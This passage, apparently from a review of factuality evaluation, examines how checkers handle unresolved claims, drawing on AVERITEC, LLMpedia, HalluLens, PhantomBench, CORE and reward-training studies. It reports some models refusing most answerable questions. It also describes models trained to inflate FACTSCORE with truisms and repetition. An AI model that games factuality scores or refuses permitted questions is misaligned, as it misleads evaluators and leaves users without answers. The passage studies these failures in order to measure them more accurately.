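| Verifier | Supported | Refuted | Unresolved | Apparent range of the error rate |
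|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 55% | 3% | 42% | 3% to 45% |
| Trained on near misses | 61% | 10% | 29% | 10% to 39% |
| Trained on random passages | 79% | 12% | 9% | 12% to 21% |
| Trained on placeholders | 92% | 8% | 0% | 8% |

The last verifier would report 92 per cent of claims as supported and leave none unresolved, although the true error rate could still be anywhere between 3 and 45 per cent. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because many of the 135 unresolved claims had search results less closely related to them than the 54 passages were to their claims, but its direction is clear. Checking a random sample of the unresolved claims would not uncover these errors, because the verifier would have labelled the claims "supported". Someone would also have to check a sample of the supported claims against their evidence.

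### Verdicts withheld by the verifier and by a rule

Verifiers also make the opposite mistake and return "not enough information" when the evidence is sufficient. Of the 33 such cases mentioned earlier, Pavlíček and colleagues traced 15 to the verifier and 18 to rules that overrode it. One of these rules accepts a "supported" verdict only if the verifier has marked at least one passage as supporting.

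One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The verifier concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because there was no supporting passage, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". In all five cases of this kind, a rule that took the verdict from the passages would have produced the right label.

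The most damaging rule added a second check, of who had said something and when, to claims about what someone had said. It identified these claims using a list of reporting verbs, and wrongly included a claim that 35 per cent of revenue "goes to states" because it matched "states" as a verb. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. Together, the rules reduced correct verdicts on 100 AVERITEC claims from 71 to 65, but made little difference on Wikipedia claims.

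In the 15 cases where the verifier itself withheld a verdict, it seems to have applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. For instance, it did not accept a film's description as science fiction as proof that it was not a horror film. In four cases it did not treat a claim's origin, such as a satirical website, as a refutation. A language model proposed these explanations and nobody validated them independently, so they are tentative.

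Other verifiers had the same problem. Ten models read the same evidence for 215 claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted", and each returned "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of them. The 9-billion-parameter model used in the main experiment did so least often, even compared with two larger models from the same family. Across all ten models, rules accounted for 85 of the 476 withheld verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence in this comparison was always sufficient, so the models may have been right to withhold some verdicts.

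### A larger collection to search

In the same study, Pavlíček and colleagues tested what happens when a search has more to find by checking 65 Wikipedia claims labelled NEI against two collections. The first contained only a few dozen sentences that annotators had chosen as evidence for other claims. It held nothing about the subject of 39 claims, and the system was wrong on only one of those. For the other 26, it held evidence for a related claim, and the system was wrong on 15. As in the NEI-CAP experiments, missing evidence was easy to recognise when the passages were off the subject and hard when they were close to it.

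The second collection was a full snapshot of Wikipedia, with 5.4 million pages. The system labelled 14 of the 65 NEI claims correctly, down from 49, and 48 of its 51 errors were definite verdicts. It was correct on 67 (28 per cent) of 238 further NEI claims that the researchers had not used before. Accuracy on the supported and refuted claims hardly changed. A larger collection contains related passages for almost every claim, and the verifier usually treated them as decisive.

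Some of those definite verdicts may have been right. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified them, and FEVER's annotators had only a few minutes for each claim, so an NEI label does not guarantee that Wikipedia contains no evidence for or against the claim. Small differences in this study also mean little, because 20 of 293 verdicts changed when the researchers ran the same test twice with identical evidence from the small collections.

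### Results from the AVERITEC competitions

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that tested seven complete systems on 1,000 real-world claims. Each system had to run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim, which limited the teams to fairly small models. The winning system scored 33.2 per cent on a measure that credits a verdict only if the system also retrieved enough of the evidence that annotators had found.

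Pavlíček and colleagues and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) both report that no system scored above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". About 42 claims (4.2 per cent) had the first label and about 17 (1.7 per cent) had the second. If the scores for each label are shares of claims, as the overall score is, no system earned credit for more than four claims with the first label or one with the second.

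The low scores have at least two explanations besides poor judgement. Refuted claims made up 72 per cent of the set, so a team lost very little by ignoring the rare labels. Credit also depended on finding evidence similar to the annotators', so a system could correctly conclude that the evidence was insufficient and still get no credit because its search had returned different material. The scores therefore don't show whether a system failed to recognise insufficient evidence or only found different evidence from the annotators.

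There is stronger evidence that verifiers struggle to recognise conflicting evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* notes that the original AVERITEC baseline almost never predicted the conflicting-evidence label correctly, even when given the annotators' own evidence. That study therefore included extra claims with the two rare labels and reported their results separately. In a related competition on claims that combine images and text, described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), all systems scored close to zero on both labels.

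### Search snippets and whole pages

Better evidence might resolve more claims without any change to the verifier. Many checkers, including VERISCORE, give the verifier only the short snippets that a search engine returns with each link. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) estimate that these snippets are 20 to 40 tokens long and argue that they often lead to an inconclusive verdict when the full page would settle the claim. Their checker downloads whole pages and selects the relevant parts. It also skips the search for claims that the model can confidently judge from memory.

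Wan and colleagues compared several checkers with human labels on long answers to 400 questions. They used their own version of F1@K, which rewards both precision and the number of supported claims. The score was 0.792 with human labels, 0.780 with FaStfact, 0.899 with VERISCORE and 0.960 with SAFE.

FaStfact came much closer to the human score, but the comparison doesn't establish that whole pages were the reason, because FaStfact also extracts claims differently and relies partly on the model's memory. The checkers that used snippets scored too high, whereas they should have scored too low if the main fault of snippets were leaving true claims unresolved. They may have accepted claims that the snippets did not establish, or extracted a different set of claims that was easier to support.

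FaStfact scored biographies too high, at 0.677, compared with 0.522 from the human labels. Its verdicts exactly matched the human ones on 69 per cent of the claims in biographies and 85 per cent of claims overall.

Whole pages also help only if the verifier receives the right part of them. Pavlíček and colleagues checked 100 AVERITEC claims first against short answers written by annotators and then against archived web pages. Correct verdicts fell from 65 to 36. Most of the cited evidence was lost in the search. The archives held every cited page for 39 claims, but the search found passages from all of those pages for only nine of these claims, and the verifier received them for six.

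Whole pages should still help with a claim such as the one about the footbridge, if the designer's name appears three paragraphs below the sentence that the search engine displays. But a drop in the number of unresolved claims does not by itself establish an improvement. Longer documents contain more sentences that mention the right people and places without settling the claim, and the number would also fall if the verifier mistook more of these for support.

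### From fixed evidence to the open web

None of these experiments measures how often a verifier would make each mistake on the open web. Qiu and colleagues tested one type of insufficient evidence at a time, whereas in a real search the evidence can be missing, irrelevant, partial, out of date and contradictory all at once. They also chose their 54 cases for their difficulty, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such passages are in search results. The error rates in the table of 320 claims would differ with another search engine or another kind of text.

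The competition collections are more realistic, but their organisers had already done some of the searching. For the second AVERITEC task, Akhtar and colleagues gave each claim its own store of about 1,000 web addresses, with usable text from about 600 of them. Each store included the documents the annotators had used. The organisers added results from Google queries based partly on the annotators' questions and answers, and removed pages not available before the claim was made.

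Someone checking a new claim has no such store. Their search may return pages that repeat the claim, pages that appeared because of it, or text written to mislead a checker. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that their tests did not include later documents or deliberately misleading text. To measure a verifier's false-support rate under those conditions, people have to read a sample of its "supported" verdicts beside the pages it retrieved.

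## Measurements on obscure subjects

When few people have written about a subject, a checker leaves more claims about it unresolved, however good its verifier is. The model that wrote the claims was probably also trained on less text about the subject, so it may make more mistakes. Both effects lower the share of claims marked as supported, and a low score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

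### A million articles written from memory

The largest measurement of this kind comes from LLMpedia, an encyclopedia of 1,008,947 articles that Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write without access to any source. They started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. For each subject, the model planned six or seven section headings, wrote the article and marked names in it as links. A filter removed generic terms and duplicates, and the remaining names became the next subjects, up to six links away from Bush. The number of links is a rough guide to obscurity. There were 2,344 subjects two links from Bush and 191,364 six links away.

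The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller OpenAI model. It extracted up to ten claims from an article and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page. If the subject had no Wikipedia page, a program searched the web and supplied up to three pages. The program favoured 133 sites with preset quality scores, including encyclopedias, government agencies and academic publishers.

In the random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 have subjects with a Wikipedia page. The judge found 68.4 per cent of the claims in these articles supported, 1.2 per cent refuted and 30.5 per cent unresolved. Saeed and Razniewski point out that the supported share is more than 21 points below the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and that unresolved claims account for most of the gap. But a multiple-choice test has an answer key, so none of its answers can go unresolved. Excluding unresolved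 claims, about 98 per cent are supported, several points above the MMLU score.

### Two links and six links from the starting subject

The choice of denominator matters even more when articles are compared by their distance from Bush.

| | Two links away | Six links away |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| Refuted | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Unresolved | 14.4% | 43.0% |
| Error rate if unresolved claims count as errors | 15.4% | 44.0% |
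| Error rate among resolved claims | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The model makes almost three times as many errors on the more distant subjects under one rule, but its error rate hardly changes under the other.

Saeed and Razniewski average their figures by article, so a short, poorly documented article counts as much as a well-documented one. This affects the error rate among resolved claims most. If an article has one supported claim, one refuted claim and eight unresolved ones, its error rate is 50 per cent, which counts as much as a rate based on ten resolved claims. The last row of the table is the average refuted share divided by the average resolved share. Averaging the articles' error rates instead gives higher figures, but these are also below 4 per cent. The comparison starts at two links because the sample for one link contains only ten articles.

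The table also leaves out subjects that have no Wikipedia page, which are more common further from Bush. In an earlier round of results, Wikipedia covered 92 per cent of sampled subjects two links away and 60 per cent of those at least five links away.

If the definite verdicts are correct, the true error rate is between 1 and 15 per cent at two links and between 1 and 44 per cent at six. These ranges overlap, so the model could be wrong 10 per cent of the time at both distances if about 62 per cent of the unresolved claims were false at two links and 21 per cent at six. It could also be far less accurate on the distant subjects.

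### Unrecorded knowledge or invention

Saeed and Razniewski favour the first possibility. They attribute the decline mainly to thinner evidence, because the unresolved share grows with distance while refutations stay rare. On this reading, the model knows many things that the sources don't record. The same counts also fit a model that invents details. Two sets of assumptions, both made up for illustration, produce the tally for 1,000 claims six links away:

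| | Mostly unrecorded knowledge | Mostly invention |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 950 | 620 |
| True claims that the evidence confirms | 560 (59%) | 560 (90%) |
| False claims that the evidence refutes | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 380 (3%) |
| Unresolved claims that are false | 40 of 430 (9%) | 370 of 430 (86%) |

A short page contradicts few claims, so refutations can stay rare even if the model invents a lot. The invention column is probably too pessimistic, because a short page would also be unlikely to confirm 90 per cent of the true claims about its subject. But the tally gives no reason to prefer the other column.

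The model's instructions give reason to expect some invention. Every article had to be about 716 words long, the average for Wikipedia, with text under every planned heading. Articles on lesser-known subjects also had to contain 15 to 30 links to named people, places, organisations or works. With only three facts to draw on about a village schoolteacher, the model would have had to fill the remaining space with other material. The default instructions also required it to acknowledge uncertainty, which may have reduced invention somewhat.

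Another test by Saeed and Razniewski also suggests that some unresolved claims are invented. In some runs, the model first wrote a fact sheet about the subject, keeping only facts in which its confidence was at least 0.75, and then wrote the article. The unresolved share fell from 6.0 to 3.4 per cent, and the refuted share from 4.5 to 3.6 per cent. If unresolved claims were just facts missing from Wikipedia, asking the model to stick to what it was sure of should have made less difference. The evidence is weak, though, because the fact sheet may also have steered the articles towards better-known facts, which Wikipedia is more likely to record.

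Researchers could get much stronger evidence by checking a random sample of the unresolved claims by hand. They could take 100 claims from each distance and search local newspapers, archives, sources in other languages and pages about related people. If they settled all 100 from the six-link articles, they would know the error rate to within about four points either way, instead of knowing only that it lies in a 43-point range. Some claims would remain unsettled, which would widen that margin. Applying Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' figure of 43 per cent false to the unresolved claims would give error rates of about 7 per cent at two links and 19 per cent at six. That calculation assumes that the false share is the same at both distances, which is the point in dispute.

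A hand search would also show whether the subjects exist. The model chose them all, and it reached a subject six links from Bush by taking a name from one article as the subject of the next, six times. It may have invented some of the subjects that no source mentions.

### The judge's treatment of silence

Saeed and Razniewski have published two rounds of results, both comparing LLMpedia with Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI, on the same 1,000 titles. These were among the most heavily edited pages on Wikipedia, so obscurity was not a factor. The figures below come from checks against Wikipedia.

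| | LLMpedia, earlier | LLMpedia, later | Grokipedia, earlier | Grokipedia, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 84.0% | 86.0% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Refuted | 8.4% | 0.8% | 20.3% | 1.8% |
| Unresolved | 7.6% | 13.3% | 9.7% | 19.1% |
| Precision among resolved claims | 89.8% | 98.6% | 76.7% | 97.3% |

LLMpedia's articles had the same average length in both rounds, so the texts probably did not change, but the judging evidently did. The later round used the rule that a lack of evidence never counts as refuting a claim, and the earlier round probably did not. The refuted share fell to about a tenth of its earlier value for both encyclopedias. LLMpedia's lead in precision shrank from 13.1 points to 1.3, and its lead in supported share from 14.0 points to 6.9.

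The rule also affects the comparison by distance. In the earlier round, the refuted share rose from 5.4 per cent at two links to 8.8 per cent at five or more. In the later round it stayed at about 1 per cent, which is the main basis for the claim that the model does not hallucinate more on distant subjects. Some of the claims refuted in the earlier round were surely just not mentioned in the evidence. But the rule also prevents the judge from refuting a claim because a complete list leaves it out, for example when a film's full cast list doesn't include the actor named in the claim. The refuted share in the later round is therefore probably too low.

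A human annotator also checked 99 of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The annotator agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" and 31 of the "insufficient". In a similar check of 30 verdicts on web evidence, agreement was again lowest for "refuted", at 70 per cent. The annotator saw only the evidence that the judge had used, so the audit measures how accurately the judge assessed that evidence, not whether the claims were true.

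Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the annotator judged 37 of the 99 claims supported and the judge 33. (Their totals contain an error, since they show the annotator assigning only 24 claims to "refuted" after accepting 27 such verdicts.) But this depends on the sample having equal numbers of each verdict. In the articles themselves, supported verdicts outnumber refuted ones by more than 50 to 1, so wrongly supported claims matter far more than wrongly refuted ones. If the annotator's rejection rate of 4 in 33 held generally, it would remove about 8 points from the supported share of 68.4 per cent. Corrections to the other two verdicts would add back at most 2 points, leaving about 62 per cent. Four rejections are too few for a firm estimate, but the error probably does not average out to zero.

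### Subjects without a Wikipedia page

The web check found usable evidence on 311 of the 433 subjects in the random sample that Wikipedia does not cover. The judge marked 57.6 per cent of the claims about these 311 subjects as supported, 0.6 per cent as refuted and 41.8 per cent as unresolved. So the model had real information about many subjects missing from Wikipedia.

The figures exclude the other 122 subjects. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that this may favour subjects with better public documentation. If every claim about those 122 counted as unresolved, the supported share for subjects without a Wikipedia page would be 41 per cent instead of 58. For the whole sample of 1,000 articles, it would be about 57 per cent.

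The filter on sources probably removed useful evidence as well. The program gave an unfamiliar website a quality score of 35 out of 100 unless its address ended in .edu, .gov or .org, and it downloaded full pages only from sites that scored at least 60. A Hungarian local-history site, like the one that listed Ilse Varga at a school in Szeged, would normally have scored too low. Such sites are often the only ones that describe obscure people. The program also searched only for the subject's name, so it could miss a fact on a page about something else, such as a bridge the person designed.

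The supported share was 10.8 points lower for subjects that Wikipedia omits than for those it covers, but the change in the source of evidence, from Wikipedia to web pages, could account for most of the gap. For the 1,000 heavily edited titles, the judge checked LLMpedia's articles against both sources. The supported share was 86.0 per cent with Wikipedia and 76.3 per cent with the web pages, a drop of 9.7 points for the same articles. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the model knows less about subjects that Wikipedia omits.

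Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, avoided this problem by using web pages as evidence for every subject. They took 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real conversations between users and chatbots; 52 per cent had no Wikipedia page. For each name, they collected the top ten Google results and removed unusable pages. They asked 15 models for a paragraph about each subject and scored the answers with the FACTSCORE method. Models consistently did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page.

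The result has the same weakness as other supported shares. A subject without a Wikipedia page lacks one of the best sources the checker could have used, so the evidence on it is likely to be thinner. Zhao and colleagues also removed any subject for which no usable page remained, and these were presumably the most obscure. Their finding could mean that models make more mistakes on subjects without a Wikipedia page, that the checker can confirm less about them, or both.

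Search did not always help the models either. On a measure that fails an answer for a single unsupported claim, Perplexity's Sonar-Large was more accurate with its web search switched off. This may be because, with search on, it copied details from pages outside the checker's ten, so the checker could not confirm them. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The fall from 80 to 16 per cent

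The steepest published decline is in Min and colleagues' 2023 paper, where ChatGPT's FACTSCORE fell from 80 per cent for the best-known people to 16 per cent for the least known. They measured fame by how often a person appeared in text of the kind used to train models. All of these people had a Wikipedia page, but FACTSCORE counts a claim as an error even if the page doesn't address it, and Min and colleagues did not report how many of the errors at each level of fame were claims the page contradicted.

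Missing records alone are unlikely to explain ChatGPT's low score on the least-known people. If about 80 per cent of its claims about them were right, Wikipedia would have had to record only a fifth of the true ones to produce that score. Generated biographies consist largely of basic facts such as nationality, birth dates and careers, which even a short page usually gives. ChatGPT's accuracy therefore probably does fall for these people, though by an unknown amount. LLMpedia's decline, however, could come from missing records alone. If GPT-5-mini were right 90 per cent of the time at both distances, Wikipedia would need to record 94 per cent of the true claims at two links and 62 per cent at six, which is quite possible.

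PerplexityAI's score also fell by half from the best-known to the least-known people, although earlier work on short questions had found that search protected models against this effect. A system that copies from web pages is less likely to invent claims, so some of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims about obscure people may have been true statements from pages whose content isn't in Wikipedia. It may also have copied errors or confused people with similar names.

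### Wikipedias of different sizes

Wikipedia's coverage also differs between languages. *FactNet* (2026) describes a large collection of facts linked to passages in Wikipedia's different language editions. When a subject had a page, the extraction program found at least one passage 79 per cent of the time in high-resource languages, which have plenty of digital text, and 36 per cent of the time in low-resource ones. Part of this gap may arise because the program works less well in low-resource languages, rather than because their pages contain less information.

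A checker that uses the Wikipedia of the language the model wrote in will confirm fewer claims in languages with smaller Wikipedias, even if the model is equally accurate in all of them. *Multi-FAct* (2024) found that the error in estimating FACTSCORE scaled with the length of the Wikipedia article. It therefore checked biographies in every language against English Wikipedia, chosen for its reliability and broad coverage of people.

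Checking claims in every language against English pages gives each language the same reference, but the reference is better for some languages than for others. A regional politician may have a long page in Korean and three sentences in English. A model that writes accurately about that politician in Korean would get a low score because the English page omits most of the facts. Using English pages therefore shifts the lack of evidence from small languages to people known mainly outside the English-speaking world.

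*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses checking text against Wikipedia in the same language, and identifies another source of error. The method assumes that the verifier works equally well in every language, but it does not. If the verifier fails to recognize supporting evidence more often in a low-resource language, the score drops, as it would if that language's Wikipedia had little coverage.

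The study also offers a way to separate these causes. It used the generated text as its own knowledge source, so every claim had evidence and the score should have been 100 per cent. The score was sometimes lower, which must be due to the checker, for example because it extracted claims badly or its verifier missed support. Running the test in every language would show how much of a low score the checker causes.

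### Rankings that depend on the rule

The choice of metric can change how models rank, even when the texts and verdicts stay the same. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 write about ancient Babylon, the American civil rights movement and Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, each in a neutral, a left-leaning and a conservative style. In five of the nine combinations of topic and style, the models rank differently by precision among resolved claims than by supported share. Most of the reversals are between DeepSeek and Llama.

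In neutral articles on Babylon, DeepSeek had a precision of 95.3 per cent and Llama 92.4. But 33.5 per cent of DeepSeek's claims were unresolved, compared with 28.6 per cent of Llama's, so Llama had the higher supported share, at 68.2 per cent against 63.8. In left-leaning articles on Dutch colonisation, GPT-5-mini scored 1.9 points higher than DeepSeek on precision but 1.4 points lower on supported share. Each comparison uses 54 to 90 articles per model, and the models mostly chose different subjects, so small gaps mean little on either measure.

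Refusals have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues exclude them from the average supported share, as FACTSCORE does. On that measure, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku ranked first of the 15 models at 93.4 per cent, ahead of GPT-4o at 92.3. But Haiku answered only 72.6 per cent of the requests, the lowest share of any model, while GPT-4o answered 95.5 per cent. Counting each refusal as zero would lower Haiku's score to 67.8 per cent and put it last, while GPT-4o would lead at 88.2 per cent. However, that rule unfairly gives an honest refusal the same score as a paragraph of invented facts.

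Zhao and colleagues also published a strict score, the measure on which Sonar-Large did better without search. An answer gets 1 if every claim in it is supported, and 0 if any claim is unsupported or the model refuses. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 shared first place, although GPT-3.5 had come fifth on the other measure. Its answers had the fewest claims, about 22 each, while those of the two Sonar models had more than 40, and each extra claim gives an answer another chance to fail. If an answer had 27 claims, all true, and the sources recorded each one with a probability of 98 per cent, independently of the others, it would pass only 58 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it would pass 25 per cent of the time. On thinly documented subjects, a strict score therefore mostly measures how complete the sources are.

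Comparisons between languages can go wrong in the same way. The example below uses hypothetical figures for 100 claims in each of three languages. Language A has a large Wikipedia that confirms 90 per cent of true claims and refutes 30 per cent of false ones. Languages B and C have small Wikipedias that each confirm 45 per cent of true claims. The language B Wikipedia refutes 15 per cent of false claims, and the language C Wikipedia refutes only 5 per cent. The model also invents more in language C.

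| | Language A, large Wikipedia | Language B, small Wikipedia | Language C, small Wikipedia and more invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Supported | 72 | 36 | 27 |
| Refuted | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Supported share | 72% | 36% | 27% |
| Precision among resolved claims | 92% | 92% | 93% |

The supported share is half as high in B as in A, although the model is equally accurate in both. Precision is the same in A and B, because the smaller Wikipedia in B halves confirmations and refutations alike. But precision is slightly higher in C than in A, even though the model is 20 points more accurate in A, because its invented claims in C are so hard to refute. A fair comparison between A and C would need separate estimates, for each language, of how often its sources confirm true claims and refute false ones.

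## Experiments with models that invent plausible details

The model invented more in language C than in language A, but its precision among resolved claims did not fall, because the small Wikipedia in language C contradicted so few of the inventions. Large sources have the same weakness on minor subjects. A source that records the right birth year can contradict a wrong one, but an invented detail usually concerns something nobody recorded. Even a specific detail, such as an exact date for an event that never happened, conflicts with nothing in the source.

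### Ten documented facts and ten invented details

Suppose a longer biography of Ilse Varga contains twenty claims. Ten restate facts from school lists, registers and other documents, and the search confirms them all. The model made up the other ten, for example that Varga carried her father's slide rule to every site and that she turned down a post in Vienna in 1927. No source mentions them, so the checker supports ten claims, refutes none and leaves ten unresolved. Precision among resolved claims is 10/10, or 100 per cent. The supported share is 10/20, or 50 per cent, which is correct because half of the claims are false.

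Suppose the ten details are true, and the model learned them from a local newspaper that the checker cannot search. The verdicts and scores stay the same, but now precision is right and the supported share is 50 points too low. The published rules compare as follows when expressed as error rates.

| Treatment of the ten unresolved details | Measured error rate | If the details are invented | If the details are true |
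|---|---|---|---|
| Count only contradicted claims as errors | 0% | 50 points too low | Correct |
| Leave unresolved claims out | 0% | 50 points too low | Correct |
| Count each as half an error | 25% | 25 points too low | 25 points too high |
| Count each as an error | 50% | Correct | 50 points too high |

A model could double its share of supported claims by deleting the ten details, whether or not they are true. To find out which models invent details, researchers need questions whose answers they already know.

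### Questions about things that do not exist

If a plant species does not exist, any specific fact a model gives about it is invented. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test 13 models. They created 8,000 names, such as *Penapis lusitanica* for an animal, by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked that the new names were missing from the databases the real ones came from. They also had language models brainstorm names for businesses, events and products, and kept 1,950 for which a web search found nothing, such as Storyhouse for a Hong Kong bookshop.

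The researchers then asked each model to describe these things, and another model judged whether the answer treated them as real. Its judgements matched people's about 95 per cent of the time. A separate test used 5,000 short questions that Wikipedia does answer, so refusing to answer was a mistake. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accepted swapped names | Accepted brainstormed names | Refused answerable questions |
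|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1% | 10.4% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models accepted swapped names more often than brainstormed ones, possibly because a swapped Latin name looks like the names of the thousands of real species that rarely appear in a model's training data.

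A low acceptance rate for invented names can come from general caution. Llama 3.1 8B rarely accepted an invented name, but it also refused five in six of the answerable questions and got only 8.7 per cent of them right. The Gemma models refused to discuss the invented medicines because they refused to discuss medicines at all. But caution doesn't fully explain acceptance rates, since Claude 3 Haiku refused most of the answerable questions and still accepted most of the swapped names.

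One Claude model described the non-existent *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was about all it could confidently say. An ordinary checker would probably have left the claim about the plant unresolved.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a larger test of the same kind, with 62,411 made-up terms and names. Jung and Gonen made the terms by replacing words in real ones, sometimes with spliced words, as when "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made the names by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any term or name that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

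Six widely used models treated the made-up item as real in 16.2 per cent of answers when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant. Models therefore seem more likely to invent details when a request assumes that its subject exists, as a request for a biography does. Failure rates also differed widely between models, with 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

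Both tests rely on a failed search to establish that something doesn't exist. This is reasonable here, because a random recombination of words is unlikely to be a real name, and the searches were either broad or suited to the kind of name. But a phrase can be meaningful even if nobody has written it. For example, *PhantomBench* includes the term "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can harm the skin, so a model that explains the phrase as a skin inflammation caused by the drug gives a sensible interpretation. Jung and Gonen count any information about a made-up term as a hallucination, so some of the failures may be sensible interpretations like this one.

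These tests show that many models supply details about things that do not exist. They do not show how many unresolved claims in an ordinary answer are false. People mostly ask about things that exist, and a model writing about a real but obscure engineer may need to abstain on some details and supply others. Jung and Gonen argue that made-up concepts can stand in for rare real ones. They also found that the models that abstained most on made-up concepts abstained relatively often on real ones, so the test partly measures a general tendency to abstain. All the models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

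### Raising a score with obvious facts

Counting unresolved claims as errors removes the reward for invention, but a model can still raise its supported share without knowing more. If the biography with ten documented facts and ten inventions also contained ten statements such as "Ilse Varga was a person" and "Ilse Varga lived in a country", its supported share would rise from 10/20 to 20/30, or 67 per cent. Thirty such statements would bring it to 80 per cent, with all ten inventions still in place. F1@K would not prevent this, because obvious claims also count towards recall. With *K* = 20, the first ten obvious statements would raise F1@K from 0.50 to 0.80.

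In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from HOVER's, trained models to write this way. They wrote a few sample biographies made of obvious statements, and others that repeated easy facts in new words. They used these samples to generate training texts, then trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, on each style. The table shows the models' FACTSCOREs for biographies.

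| Model and style | FACTSCORE | FACTSCORE with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 writing truisms scored 28 points higher than Mistral writing real biographies. Repetition did not raise GPT-2's score, probably because a model must know at least one fact about a person to have something to repeat. Scores from SAFE, which checks claims against search results, were also easy to inflate.

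CORE, the remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose, selects claims before the checker verifies them. It never keeps two claims if one of them implies the other, which removes repetition. It also gives each claim a weight,

*w*(*c*) = −log P(*c* | obvious facts)

where the obvious facts are statements true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists. A claim that is nearly certain given these facts has a weight close to zero. The program then chooses the permitted set of claims with the greatest total weight. This also stops a model from listing every possibility. If a text claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, the program keeps the combined claim, which is false, instead of two halves of which one must be true.

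In another test, the researchers turned about half of the supported claims in normal biographies into false ones and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FACTSCORE, but they never did on CORE.

CORE does not solve the problem of unresolved claims. An invented detail such as a slide rule is informative and implies no other claim, so CORE would keep it, and the checker would still find no evidence. The experiment also used models that the researchers had trained to write badly, so it shows a weakness in the metric but not how often ordinary models exploit it. Training a model on a metric shows whether the model learns to exploit such a weakness on its own.

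### What models learn when the score is a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the highest-rewarded ones more likely. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards that treat unresolved claims differently. One was the share of an answer's claims that VeriScore marks as supported, so each unresolved claim lowered it. The other, called binary retrieval-augmented reward, was 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The verifier's instructions explicitly allow information that the pages do not mention.

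Inventing details is risky under an all-or-nothing reward, even one that tolerates details no page mentions, because a single conflict with a page loses the whole reward. If ten invented details each have an independent 3 per cent chance of conflicting with some page, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. If the reward were instead the share of claims that nothing contradicts, the ten inventions would lower the expected reward for a twenty-claim answer by only 1.5 per cent.

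The researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, with each reward. The table gives error rates for long and short answers, and general answer quality on AlpacaEval, as scored by a language model.

| | Before | VeriScore reward | Contradiction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Errors on WildHallucinations subjects | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
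| Wrong answers on PopQA (short factual questions) | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers on GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| Quality score on AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

For the long answers, every unsupported claim counts as an error, whether or not anything contradicts it. Even on this measure, the reward that never directly penalised unresolved claims did at least as well as the one that did. Its advantage on biographies was larger with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, where it left 46.5 per cent of claims unsupported, compared with 61.1 per cent for the other reward.

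The biographies became much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model filtered out what it was unsure of. But the counts don't show how many of the roughly 16 unsupported claims it dropped per biography were true, so readers may have lost some true details that no page recorded.

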